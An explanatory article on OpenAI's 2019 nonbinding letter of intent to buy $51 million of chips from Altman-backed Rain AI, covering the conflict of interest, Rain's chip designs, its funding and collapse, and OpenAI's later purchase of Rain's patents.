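# OpenAI's 2019 letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI

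## Rain, Altman's investment and the letter of intent, 2017 to 2019

In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on chips from Rain Neuromorphics, a small startup later renamed Rain AI. Sam Altman, who headed OpenAI, had invested his own money in Rain the year before. OpenAI never bought the chips. Wired first disclosed the letter in December 2023.

A letter of intent states that the parties mean to negotiate or make a deal. This one was nonbinding, so OpenAI could back out without paying. Even so, a startup with no product can show such a letter to investors as evidence that a customer is waiting. Altman therefore had a conflict of interest. He ran OpenAI and owned part of Rain, so his private stake could have swayed OpenAI's decision, whether or not it did.

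### What Rain set out to build

Gordon Wilson, Juan Claudio Nino and Jack Kendall founded Rain in 2017, according to AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*. Wilson was chief executive, and Nino was a materials scientist at the University of Florida. The three founders wanted to make a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate features of the brain, such as neurons and synapses, to save energy.

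The waste they hoped to remove comes from the layout of ordinary computers. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights, and running it means multiplying inputs by those weights and adding up the results, billions of times over. Graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for this work, hold the weights in memory but do the arithmetic in separate units, and moving the weights between the two takes time and electricity. Chowdhry (2024) wrote in *Rain AI* that data flow consumes 90 percent of the energy used by other AI hardware. That figure is part of Rain's sales pitch, and the share will vary with the chip and the task, but the problem is real and well known to chip designers.

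In-memory computing avoids the trip by doing the calculation where the data already are. Rain's version relied on memristors, resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them before, so that each one can store a weight. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across a memristor with conductance G (the ease with which current flows) produces a current G × V. Where several memristors feed the same wire, their currents add up:

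I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs, and the circuit computes it in one step without moving any weights. The chip is analogue and computes with continuous voltages and currents. Lee (2022) reported in *Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding* that Wilson presented this to Reuters as a selling point, since most AI chips then on the market were digital.

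Other engineers had already built memristor chips as crossbars, grids in which every input wire crosses every output wire. Crossbars are hard to scale because a layer with twice as many neurons on each side needs four times as many crossings. Kendall, Pantone and Nino (2020), in *Deep Learning in Memristive Nanowire Networks*, put the practical limit at fewer than a thousand neurons. Rain proposed to lay a mat of tiny, randomly arranged wires over a silicon chip that held the neurons. Each wire had a metal core to carry signals and a memristive shell, and wherever a wire touched one of the chip's electrodes, the contact acted as an adjustable synapse. Most neurons would have no direct link to most others, but a signal could still get from any neuron to any other in a few hops. The chip would read the network with voltages too low to disturb the memristors and train it with voltages above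 a threshold, which would shift their conductances.

Kendall and colleagues estimated a density of four million neurons per square centimetre, or 24 million on the largest chip that a standard process can print, with about 100 synapses per neuron. A chip that size would allow a layer with 12 million inputs and 12 million outputs. The widest layer in their list of existing networks had 65,536 inputs and 1,024 outputs. In its profile at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, Rain promised more than ten million neurons per square centimetre.

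The evidence was much thinner. Kendall and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, on MNIST, a standard and easy set of handwritten digits, where it misread 1.61 percent. The simulation left out temperature effects and most of the irregular behaviour of real memristors. All three authors disclosed a financial interest in the technology. They described their network as the first random nanowire design able to reproduce backpropagation, the method by which nearly all modern neural networks learn. They published this in March 2020, after OpenAI had signed the letter. Rain may have shown OpenAI more in private, but nothing it had published by 2019 came close to a chip that a laboratory could plug in. The field has moved slowly since. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) still lists MNIST classification among the successes of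 nanowire networks.

A chip that cut the energy bill by a large factor would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI. In March 2019 it wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, partly in cloud computing and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Altman gave this reason in a 2022 Rain press release, carried by Design & Reuse, saying that Rain's approach "could vastly reduce the costs of creating powerful AI models".

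The sum was large for OpenAI at the time. The whole nonprofit spent $51.5 million in 2018, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, put its 2017 spending on computing at $7.9 million in Musk, Zilis and X.AI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024). But $51 million was modest compared with the billions OpenAI expected to need, and a nonbinding letter cost it nothing up front, so OpenAI had a plausible business reason to sign. The conflict of interest remained, because even a sensible decision may still need to be made by someone without a stake in it.

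### Altman's stake and his posts

According to Rain's 2022 press release, Altman led the company's seed round, its first substantial outside investment, in 2018, before Rain took part in Y Combinator. Chowdhry puts Y Combinator first and gives the size of the seed round as $5 million. Rain's own account is probably more reliable on the order. Altss' *Rain Neuromorphics*, a copy of the accelerator's directory entry, lists the company in the summer 2018 batch. If Rain's order is right, Altman invested in the first half of that year or not much later.

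Rain told investors that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million, a figure Data Center Dynamics took from Wired. If all of it went into the seed round, he supplied at least a fifth of that round's money. The percentage of the company he received is not public.

Altman had a second link to Rain through Y Combinator, which also backed the company. He was president of Y Combinator in 2018 and left that post in March 2019.

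On paper, Altman became head of OpenAI's nonprofit at some point in 2018, the year he invested in Rain, although OpenAI first presented him to the public as CEO in March 2019. The nonprofit's tax filings list him as a director for 2017 and as director and president for 2018 and 2019, and under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the president is the chief executive officer. Even in March 2019 the division of labour was loose, and any of three people could have been responsible for a chip purchase. TechCrunch quoted an account from inside OpenAI in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman led research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management".

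Like Altman, Scott Gray, a research engineer at OpenAI, invested in Rain. The 2022 press release names Gray as an angel investor (someone who invests their own money in young companies). He worked at OpenAI in 2019, but the date of his investment is unknown, and no source connects him with the letter.

### OpenAI in 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI LP could take money from investors and give employees a share in the profits. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which now employed most of the staff, about 100 people.

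Three employees sat on that board: Brockman (the chair), Sutskever and Altman. Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. Sources disagree about the remaining seat. The version of OpenAI's announcement now on its website lists Shivon Zilis, but TechCrunch's report from the time and the 2019 tax filing list Sue Yoon, and Zilis appears in the filings only from 2020. The older records are more likely to be right, so Zilis was probably not yet a director when OpenAI signed the letter. She later joined Musk's lawsuit, in which the Rain deal is one of the grievances.

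In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders". Under the rules in its 2019 announcement, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time, and only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of OpenAI LP's investors might clash with the nonprofit's mission.

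Those limits applied only to stakes in OpenAI itself. They were meant to stop directors from putting OpenAI's profits ahead of its mission, and they did not cover a director who owned shares in one of its suppliers. Altman could have met both conditions while negotiating with Rain. Any rules for a case like his would come from the charter's general pledge, the bylaws and OpenAI's internal conflict policy.

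### The terms and the date

The text of the letter is not public, and its known terms come from press reports. OpenAI made a nonbinding commitment to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available. The Information later reported that the purchase also depended on a successful pilot of the chips. This condition is believable, since few buyers would spend $51 million on untested hardware, but The Information's only source for it was one unnamed person with knowledge of the agreement. It is not known how many chips the money would buy, what they had to achieve in the pilot, or whether the offer ever lapsed.

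If the letter included the condition, OpenAI would have paid nothing for chips that failed, but Rain could still tell investors from the day of signing that it had a $51 million customer.

The letter was signed between 11 March and early December 2019, if Altman's time as CEO is counted from the March announcement. OpenAI said on 4 December 2023 that it had signed the letter "over four years ago", and Wired reported that the signing took place while Altman was CEO. The first weeks of 2019 are also possible, because Altman was already president of the nonprofit.

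### How an organisation handles such a conflict

Directors and executives often own shares in other companies, and their organisation may have good reasons to deal with one of them. Under the usual safeguards, the person tells the board about the stake and its size, then recuses themselves from the decision and ideally from the negotiations too. Directors with no stake decide, after someone independent has checked that the terms are fair. Under these safeguards, Altman would have told the board about his Rain shares and left the talks to colleagues, one of whom would have compared Rain's chips and prices with the alternatives.

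OpenAI's bylaws loosely followed this pattern. They did not forbid a deal with a company in which a director or officer had a financial interest. That interest alone was not grounds to annul the deal if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if the deal was fair to OpenAI when the board or a committee approved it. The fairness condition did not require disclosure. The bylaws also let the board delegate the power to authorise contracts to anyone it chose, so a contract did not necessarily need a board vote.

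It is debatable whether these rules covered the Rain letter. They were the nonprofit's rules, and OpenAI LP may have signed the letter. A nonbinding letter is also arguably not a "contract or transaction", in which case a vote would not have been due until an actual purchase. But the letter could help Rain, and so Altman, long before any purchase.

OpenAI had a separate conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, states that the chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy every year, and that OpenAI's documents were available on request. When Wired asked for the records in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its disclosure policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. The conflict-of-interest rules that bound Altman in 2019 are therefore still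 unpublished.

The tax returns are also little help. ProPublica's summaries show conflict-of-interest transactions for 2016 and 2017 but none for 2018 or 2019. No money changed hands under the letter, so there may have been nothing to report.

No known public record shows who negotiated the letter, which OpenAI entity signed it, or whether the board knew of it or of Altman's stake. Altman may have disclosed everything and stayed out of the talks, or he may have arranged the deal himself. Musk and his co-plaintiffs allege in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* that Altman "caused" OpenAI to sign. They make the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but lack direct knowledge, and they cite no document to support it.

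## How Rain used the letter and how Wired disclosed it, 2020 to 2023

### The prototype and the 2022 funding round

For years after the letter, Rain had no chip to sell to OpenAI. Its hardest problem was training. A circuit of memristors computes weighted sums quickly, but no two memristors are quite alike, so a training method designed for identical parts will adjust them wrongly. Rain turned to equilibrium propagation, which bases its adjustments on the behaviour of the real circuit.

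It works in two steps. The chip receives an input, such as an image, and its voltages settle. Then the chip pushes the output voltages slightly towards the correct answer, and the whole network settles again. Each memristor's conductance G changes according to the voltage across it in the two states:

ΔG = η (V₁² − V₂²)

V₁ is the voltage before the push, V₂ is the voltage after it, and η is a small step size. If the push lowers the voltage across a memristor, its conductance rises, so more current flows through it next time. After many examples, the circuit gives better answers without any push. Each memristor needs only the voltages at its own two ends, so in principle the chip can learn without a separate processor to calculate the corrections.

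The method worked only in simulation when IEEE Spectrum's *Startup and Academics Find Path to Powerful Analog AI* described it. Wilson, Rain's chief executive, was planning a hardware proof of principle for late 2021, about two years after OpenAI signed the letter.

Rain Neuromorphics (2022) announced that in 2021 it had "taped out" its first working prototype, meaning it had sent the finished design to the factory. Rain claimed that the design could be 1,000 times more energy efficient than the best processors of the day, but the announcement included no measurements from the prototype.

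The same announcement, in February 2022, reported a $25 million funding round led by Prosperity7 Ventures, a venture capital fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco's investment arm. Several existing investors joined, including Buckley Ventures and Loup Ventures. Rain planned to triple its staff that year, and Wilson told Lee that the money would pay for more engineers as the prototype moved to its next stage.

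Altman helped promote the round. In the press release, he said he was "excited by Rain's progress" and that most companies need much more capital to reach a prototype. He also praised the company in an email to Reuters. The release described him as co-founder and CEO of OpenAI and as the leader of Rain's seed round, so his stake was public from then on, but it did not mention OpenAI's letter.

Documents for the Prosperity7 financing listed both Altman's personal investment and the letter as reasons to back Rain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*, which drew on Wired's reporting. The Decoder describes that financing as a single $33 million round in April 2022, which is probably a mistake. The $5 million seed round and the $25 million round already add up to $30 million, so $33 million fits better as the total Rain had raised by then. That total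 also fits later accounts, such as Pioneer Publishers' *Epic Venture Partners Invests $8.1m in Rain AI after Accelerated Customer Demand*, in which a further $8.1 million takes the total past $40 million.

### What the letter was worth to shareholders

Rain's shareholders could gain from the letter before OpenAI bought anything. If investors put in money because of the letter, the company would survive longer, and if the letter also led them to accept a higher price per share, existing shares would be worth more on paper.

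The $51 million order was twice the size of the 2022 round and about one and a half times the $33 million Rain had raised in total. The press release gave no valuation, but at $90 million before new cash, the possible order would equal 57 percent of the company's value. The order and the valuation are not directly comparable, because the $51 million would have been revenue, out of which Rain would have had to pay for making the chips. An investor would also have discounted the order heavily. At a one-in-ten chance of it coming, the expected revenue was $5.1 million, which was still a lot for a company that had never sold a chip.

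The size of Altman's stake in Rain is not public, so showing the effect on him requires an invented figure. Suppose he owned 5 percent before the round, and investors would have put in $25 million either way, valuing Rain at $70 million without the letter and $90 million with it.

| | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before new cash | $70 million | $90 million |
| Valuation after new cash | $95 million | $115 million |
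| Altman's share after the round | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Value of his shares | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |

In this example, the letter raises the value of Altman's stake by $1 million on paper, and OpenAI pays nothing. The new investors bear the cost, because their $25 million buys 22 percent of Rain instead of 26 percent. In general, Altman's gain is his percentage before the round multiplied by the rise in Rain's valuation before new cash. To turn that gain into money, he would have to sell his shares at that price, which is hard to do in a private company.

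The $20 million difference is also invented, and the real one may have been close to zero. Professional investors know how little a nonbinding letter guarantees. They could also see that Altman ran OpenAI and owned part of Rain. That weakened the letter as evidence of independent demand, and it meant that his investment and OpenAI's letter were not entirely separate endorsements.

OpenAI knew more than almost anyone about what AI chips had to do, and its name was worth far more to Rain in 2022 than in 2019. No public record shows how much weight Prosperity7 gave the letter. But the documents presented it as a reason to invest, so somebody involved in raising the money thought it would help.

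### The forced sale and a new chief executive

On 30 November 2023, Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* reported that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares in Rain. The order came from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CFIUS issued the order sometime in the previous year. CFIUS would not comment, and neither Rain nor Prosperity7 replied. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought the shares, according to the data company PitchBook.

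CFIUS can review even a minority stake in a company that makes sensitive technology, for instance if the investor gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. It is not publicly known whether Prosperity7 had either at Rain. Bloomberg put the order in the context of a wider American worry that Gulf funds might have close ties to China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and the US government was trying to keep China from getting advanced AI chips.

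The forced sale was still unusual. CFIUS more often attaches conditions to a deal or objects before it closes. The best-known forced sales had involved Chinese owners, such as Kunlun, which sold the dating app Grindr in 2020. Saudi Arabia is a long-standing American partner, and $25 million is small next to the multibillion-dollar deals that CFIUS was reviewing that year. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO's Reinstatement Raises Concerns Over $51 Million AI Chip Deal* reported that Rain had also taken money from the Chinese company Baidu without such trouble, and attributed the difference to Prosperity7's possible ties to the Saudi government.

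The sale moved shares from one investor to another, so it did not itself take back the cash Rain had received. But Rain lost its largest known backer just when it needed money to finish a chip. Investors often back a startup again in later rounds, and Prosperity7, a $1 billion fund, no longer could. International Business Times suggested that the forced exit might delay OpenAI's chip order, which assumes that OpenAI had placed one.

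Wilson wrote on LinkedIn, also on 30 November, that he had recently stepped down as Rain's chief executive and would stay on as an adviser, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI is paying out $51 million to a chip startup* (2023). Rain told investors that it wanted an industry veteran as his permanent successor. Data Center Dynamics placed the leadership change after the forced sale, which makes a connection plausible, but Wilson gave no reason for leaving.

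### Wired's article

Paresh Dave disclosed the letter in Wired on 3 December 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman and days after he returned. Dave's *Documents* (2023), a one-sentence summary on the news site Techmeme, mentioned the letter together with Altman's own investment.

According to Business Insider, Dave had seen a copy of the letter and disclosures that Rain had made to investors. The copy is strong evidence that OpenAI signed the letter and of its terms. The disclosures show what Rain told people it wanted money from, so its forecasts and claims about the chip need more caution.

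Rain claimed that its chips could offer up to 100 times the computing power of GPUs and, for training, up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency. At 10,000 times the efficiency, a training run that used $10 million of electricity on GPUs would use $1,000 of it on Rain's hardware. The previous year's press release had claimed a factor of 1,000. The two efficiency figures may not measure the same thing, but Rain had no finished product to test either figure on. International Business Times reported in December 2023 that the company expected to tape out a test chip that month. Three days before Wired's article, Bloomberg had described the technology as still at an early stage.

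Rain also told investors that it could ship its first hardware to customers as early as October 2024. That left ten months to manufacture the test chip, find its faults, correct the design and produce a version for sale. The schedule allowed little time for corrections, which first chips usually need.

By then Rain was also building a different chip from the "fully analog neural network" its press release had promised in 2022. In December 2023 Data Center Dynamics described Rain's project as digital in-memory computing based on neuromorphic principles. The new chips still did their calculations where the data were stored, but with ordinary ones and zeros. According to International Business Times, they were meant for phones, drones and robots, whereas OpenAI trained its models in data centres. The letter may have been broad enough to cover such a chip, but an investor in 2023 who took it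 as a sign of demand was relying on a four-year-old expression of interest in a technology that Rain had since largely changed.

By 2023, an order that would have transformed Rain had become very small by the industry's standards. The Decoder compared the $51 million with the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, whose data-centre business took in $14.51 billion in one quarter of that year. At that rate, Nvidia took in $51 million in under eight hours.

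Rain told investors that it had discussed sales with Google, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but International Business Times reported no confirmation from any of them. Bloomberg could not determine whether Altman was still active in Rain, or whether Rain had any part in his plan to raise billions of dollars for a new chip venture. Altman's role in the letter also remained unclear after Wired's article.

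Wired published OpenAI's reply on 4 December, a day after the article. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, confirmed that OpenAI had signed the letter and stressed that it was nonbinding. "We have not proceeded with next steps," the statement continued, in the version carried by the newsletter AIPressRoom. Wood added that OpenAI was open to further talks with Rain. OpenAI had therefore made no purchase in the four years since signing the letter, although the letter was still appearing in material for investors well after 2019.

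### From a letter to a payment

Wired first wrote in its headline that OpenAI had "Committed to Buying" the chips. It later softened the headline, and the newer wording survives in the title of a law firm's notice about the article, Greenberg Traurig's *OpenAI Agreed to Buy $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup* (2023). Both versions overstate the deal, because a company that has committed or agreed to buy normally owes the seller something if it changes its mind. OpenAI had signed a nonbinding letter of intent and owed Rain nothing.

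Other outlets went further in their headlines. Business Insider wrote that OpenAI was "paying out" $51 million, although the article's first sentence correctly described a letter of intent. *Rain AI shook hands with OpenAI* (Çıtak, 2023) had the phrase "$51 million deal" in the line under its headline, but its text also mentioned a letter of intent. Anyone who saw only the headlines would have concluded that OpenAI was sending money to its chief executive's startup.

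A second mistake was to describe the purchase as an investment. The report that AIPressRoom carried described a letter of intent "to invest $51 million" and called Rain a company "poised to get OpenAI funding". International Business Times also wrote of a commitment to invest, in an article that quoted OpenAI's point that the letter was nonbinding. An investment would have given OpenAI shares in Rain and paid for the chip's development in advance. Under the letter, OpenAI would have received chips, and only once Rain had made them.

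Gizmodo's *Sam Altman May Have Found a Loophole to Cash in at OpenAI* made several errors. It said the Saudi fund held a "$25 million stake", but $25 million was the size of the whole round, which Prosperity7 shared with other investors. It said OpenAI had "first dibs" on the chips, though none of the letter's known terms put OpenAI ahead of other customers. It also said Altman "would profit" from the deal. He could have profited if OpenAI had bought the chips, or because the letter helped Rain raise money. But by December 2023 OpenAI had not bought them, and nobody had shown how much the letter had added to the value of his shares.

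## Rain's failure and OpenAI's purchase of its patents, 2024 to 2025

### A different chip for different customers

By 2024 Rain had dropped the nanowires and memristors. Its new digital chip used SRAM, the fast memory in ordinary processors, with small arithmetic circuits among the memory cells.

A typical chip of this kind stores every weight as a binary number and takes in its inputs one binary digit at a time. Multiplying a weight by a single digit is easy, because the digit is either 0 or 1. An adder sums the results for all the weights, and the chip moves on to the next digit, counting each sum at the right power of two:

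Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ = Σₖ 2ᵏ (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ)

Here wᵢ is a weight, xᵢ is its input, and xᵢₖ is the digit of that input worth 2ᵏ. To multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5, which is 101 in binary, the chip adds 3 × 4, 0 × 2 and 3 × 1 to get 15.

The digital circuit needs several steps to produce a sum that the analogue one would have produced in one. The extra steps use more power, so Rain gave up part of the energy saving it had hoped for. In return it got exact answers, identical behaviour from every chip and a design that a standard factory could make. It also no longer needed a special training method to cope with mismatched memristors.

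Ross Pantone, a co-author of the 2020 nanowire paper and by then Rain's head of product, gave the company's account in *Agents need faster chips*, a Cerebral Valley interview from about early 2025. He said Rain tried several techniques in its first years and by 2022 felt it had found the right one. It then raised its $25 million and started several chip projects at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Rain had promised an analogue chip in the press release for that round, so it seems to have spent much of its investors' money on a different design.

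In May 2024 Rain was still aiming at small devices, now including virtual-reality goggles and wearables, according to Chowdhry. It planned to have its first chip ready for customers in 2025. It was also in talks to license its designs to chip companies and to "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centres. Licensing would have let Rain bring in money without manufacturing anything.

This was a poor fit for OpenAI. A phone chip runs a finished model for one person, while OpenAI trains its models on thousands of linked chips, which need a lot of memory and fast connections to one another. SRAM is bulky, and a processor of ordinary size has room for a few hundred megabytes of it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, or 175 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it entirely from SRAM would take hundreds of chips. The alternative is to fetch the weights from separate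 memory, which in-memory computing is meant to avoid. OpenAI might have found a use for Rain's chips in some future device, but they would not have made training cheaper, which Altman had hoped Rain's chips would do.

By early 2025 Rain had turned back towards data centres. Its next product, Ocean Beach, was meant to run very large models and handle post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Rain argued that memory had become the bottleneck. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip must read all the weights it needs for each word or part of a word, and it does only a couple of calculations with each weight. A modern GPU can do hundreds of calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle. A chip that kept more memory close to its arithmetic units could have been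 useful to OpenAI, at least for running models and for post-training.

By then, Pantone said, Rain had working test chips called Puget Sound, which TSMC had made on its 6-nanometre process, and software that could translate models written in a standard programming framework to run on them. This was progress from the simulations of 2020, but Puget Sound was a test platform, and Rain kept pushing back the date for a product.

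| When Rain gave the date | Product | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2023 | First hardware for customers | October 2024 | No known shipment |
| May 2024 | First chip ready for customers | 2025 | Test chips only |
| Early 2025 | Ocean Beach | 2026 | Rain laid off nearly all its staff in June 2025 |

No licensing deal is publicly known either.

### The failed funding round

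In November 2024 Altman was personally asking OpenAI's investors to put money into Rain, according to the New York Post's *Sam Altman seeks backers for AI chipmaker to challenge Nvidia*. Rain wanted $150 million at a valuation of about $600 million, up from $90 million in 2022. The Post's unnamed source said that Altman had introduced the company to "all his investors". OpenAI declined to comment. Some of the report's details are doubtful, such as its description of the 2022 round as a seed round, but later events are consistent with Rain seeking roughly this much money.

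Altman's pitch raised a separate conflict of interest, because he stood to gain from a higher valuation and OpenAI's investors had reasons to stay on good terms with him. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told the Post that Altman's backing was "a huge vote of confidence" for any company, but Rain's funding round still failed.

Rain told investors in 2022 that its money would last through early 2025, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*, a repost of Wired's article. By the time of the Cerebral Valley interview, it had raised about $20 million more, for a total of $53 million, but it still ran short of money when it had originally projected. The extra money may have gone to chip design, which is expensive for TSMC's advanced processes, and to the experienced engineers Rain was hiring from larger companies.

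In May 2025 the New York Post reported that the $150 million round had collapsed and that Rain was exploring a sale. The article's opening sentence, quoted in Parsers VC's directory entry *Rain*, puts OpenAI "among the suitors". Telecomlive's summary of the article, *Chip startup Rain AI backed by Sam Altman up for sale*, says talks had gone on for weeks without an offer and names no other possible buyer.

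AIM Research, which also drew on the Post, added that Rain was seeking a $3 million bridge loan, short-term money to keep a company going until it finds a buyer or a larger investment. That was 2 percent of what Rain had tried to raise a few months earlier. If Rain had 40 employees at $250,000 a year each, the loan would have paid them for less than four months. Rain is not known to have confirmed the loan, and it is unclear whether anyone made it.

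AIM Research also reported that Passo, Wilson's successor as chief executive, had left for personal reasons and that Kendall, a co-founder, had taken over. Kendall, whose new position Rain AI confirmed on its website, was the company's third chief executive in about 18 months. The same page listed Altman among its backers and Scott Gray, still an OpenAI employee, among its advisers.

An unnamed source quoted by AIM Research called the founders "good engineers and poor salesmen". That may partly explain Rain's failure, but the company also had no product to sell. The article describes Rain's struggle to win contracts or letters of intent but does not mention the letter from OpenAI. Six years after the signing, people apparently no longer saw that letter as strong evidence of demand.

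### What OpenAI considered and what it bought

The fullest account of the sale talks is Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (2026), a newsletter from The Information published more than a year after Rain's collapse. It came out on or shortly after 5 August 2026, since it covers earnings that Shopify and Figma announced that day. Its sources on the talks are unnamed people with knowledge of them.

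According to these people, Rain began looking for a buyer in February 2025, three months before the Post's report. It spoke to OpenAI staff, including Richard Ho, then head of hardware. Ho told Rain's executives that he might want the company's engineers but did not want its intellectual property, which ruled out an acquisition. Someone then told the executives to list every employee in a spreadsheet, rank them and describe their strengths and weaknesses. AIM Research had reported in May that OpenAI was interviewing Rain's employees, which fits this account.

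OpenAI did not go ahead with the hires. On 18 June 2025 Intel announced that it had recruited Jean-Didier Allegrucci, who had led Rain's chip engineering for about a year after 17 years at Apple. Rain laid off nearly all its remaining staff that month.

A few months later OpenAI bought a number of Rain's patents after all. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous online dossier, cites the US patent office's public register of ownership changes for the transfer of 17 patents from Rain to OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI's operating company, on 21 October 2025. An anonymous dossier is weak evidence, but the date agrees with Palazzolo's account and anyone can check the transfer in the register.

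PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts 16 Rain patents held by OpenAI. The difference may come from how each source groups related filings. The publication numbers on PatentVest's list suggest that eight are granted patents and eight are published applications. Roughly half concern the analogue designs, including the original random nanowire network and equilibrium propagation. The others cover digital in-memory computing. One describes a way to link stacked layers of a chip by magnetic coupling, so that the layers don't have to line up perfectly, and another describes a way to protect a chip's weights against radiation.

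OpenAI's reason for changing its mind is unknown. A failed company's patents may be cheap, and a company designing its own chips has a reason to keep related patents away from anyone who might sue over them. Rain's patents also date back to 2018, whereas OpenAI filed none of its own before mid-2022, according to PatentVest. No source links Rain's patents to any OpenAI product.

The price is also unknown. Palazzolo could not learn it, and parties can register a transfer without stating what the buyer paid.

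OpenAI bought only Rain's patents, but several websites state that it acquired the company, which would have included Rain's staff, contracts and debts. Altss marks Rain "Acquired", and PatentVest dates an acquisition to 2024, which cannot be right because Rain was still independent and looking for a buyer in the spring of 2025. Signalbase's *OpenAI Acquires Rain AI in Undisclosed Deal* (2026) gives the date as 6 August 2026 and predicts that Rain's team will join OpenAI, although Rain had laid off nearly all of that team 14 months earlier. Signalbase probably misread a report about patents, since its date falls a day after the earnings news in Palazzolo's newsletter.

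### Did Altman's stake help Rain?

The Information contrasted Rain with companies such as Cerebras and Helion, which Altman had also backed and which benefited from doing business with OpenAI. It interpreted Rain's case as showing that an investment from Altman does not guarantee OpenAI's help. The facts support that much, since OpenAI turned down the company and did not pursue its engineers, and Rain all but closed.

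The chip purchase depended on a successful pilot, and Rain never had a product to sell, so OpenAI never had to choose between Rain's chips and better ones. The outcome therefore does not show that OpenAI resisted a temptation to favour its chief executive's company. Even a company that wanted to do Altman a favour would have hesitated to spend $51 million on hardware that did not exist. The letter and Altman's introductions to OpenAI's backers also helped Rain, and they cost OpenAI little or nothing.

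The patent purchase was itself a deal between OpenAI and a company Altman had backed. His gain was probably small. If, for example, OpenAI paid $5 million, Rain had no debts, and investors shared the money in proportion to their investments, Altman would have received a little under $100,000 for his roughly $1 million of the $53 million invested. Creditors are paid first when a company is wound up, so he may have received nothing. Even a small gain calls for disclosure and recusal, but no public record shows who approved the purchase or whether Altman stayed out of it.

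Rain's failure is also weak evidence about how OpenAI made its decision in 2019. Many chip startups fail, and if Rain had succeeded, Altman would have had the same conflict of interest with far more money at stake.

### Where OpenAI got its chips

OpenAI went on to rely on much larger suppliers. In November 2026, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026), it agreed to take 457 megawatts of computing capacity built on AMD chips over six years. It also developed Jalapeño, its own chip for running models, reportedly with Broadcom (Gizchina, *OpenAI Rumored to Be Developing Custom AI Chip “Jalapeño” With Broadcom*, 2026). In the first test results, which OpenAI published in August 2026, Jalapeño did up to 1.9 times as much work per watt, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026). OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of the year.

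## The letter in inquiries into Altman's investments, 2023 to 2026

### The firing and the new conflict rules

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, 16 days before Wired disclosed the letter. Its announcement gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and no examples. The Wall Street Journal later reported that his possible conflicts of interest had contributed to the firing. Some of the directors who fired him felt they knew too little about his startup holdings to tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies under OpenAI's name.

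No known account of the firing mentions Rain. Three of the four directors who removed Altman (Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley) were also on the board in 2019, so they should know whether the board heard about the letter at the time. None of them is known to have spoken about it publicly.

In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) overstated the link between his investments and his firing. It wrote that the board had asked him to step down because it knew so little about his investments, but the Journal article the committee cited had described them as only one contributing factor.

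After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his firing, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The summary ruled out several causes, including worries about product safety and OpenAI's finances. It neither named his outside investments as a cause nor ruled them out. OpenAI has not published the full report.

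OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and the new board set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman. In April 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI had never disclosed the policy's details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee would now have to approve a nonbinding letter like Rain's or only an actual purchase.

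Bret Taylor, the board's chair, defended Altman that month as "uniquely qualified" to lead OpenAI, but this doesn't show how the board handles his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of its deal with Reddit is better evidence. In it, OpenAI disclosed that Altman owned Reddit shares, that its chief operating officer had led the deal, and that its independent directors had approved it. If that account is accurate, OpenAI followed the usual safeguards. It is not known to have published anything similar about the Rain letter.

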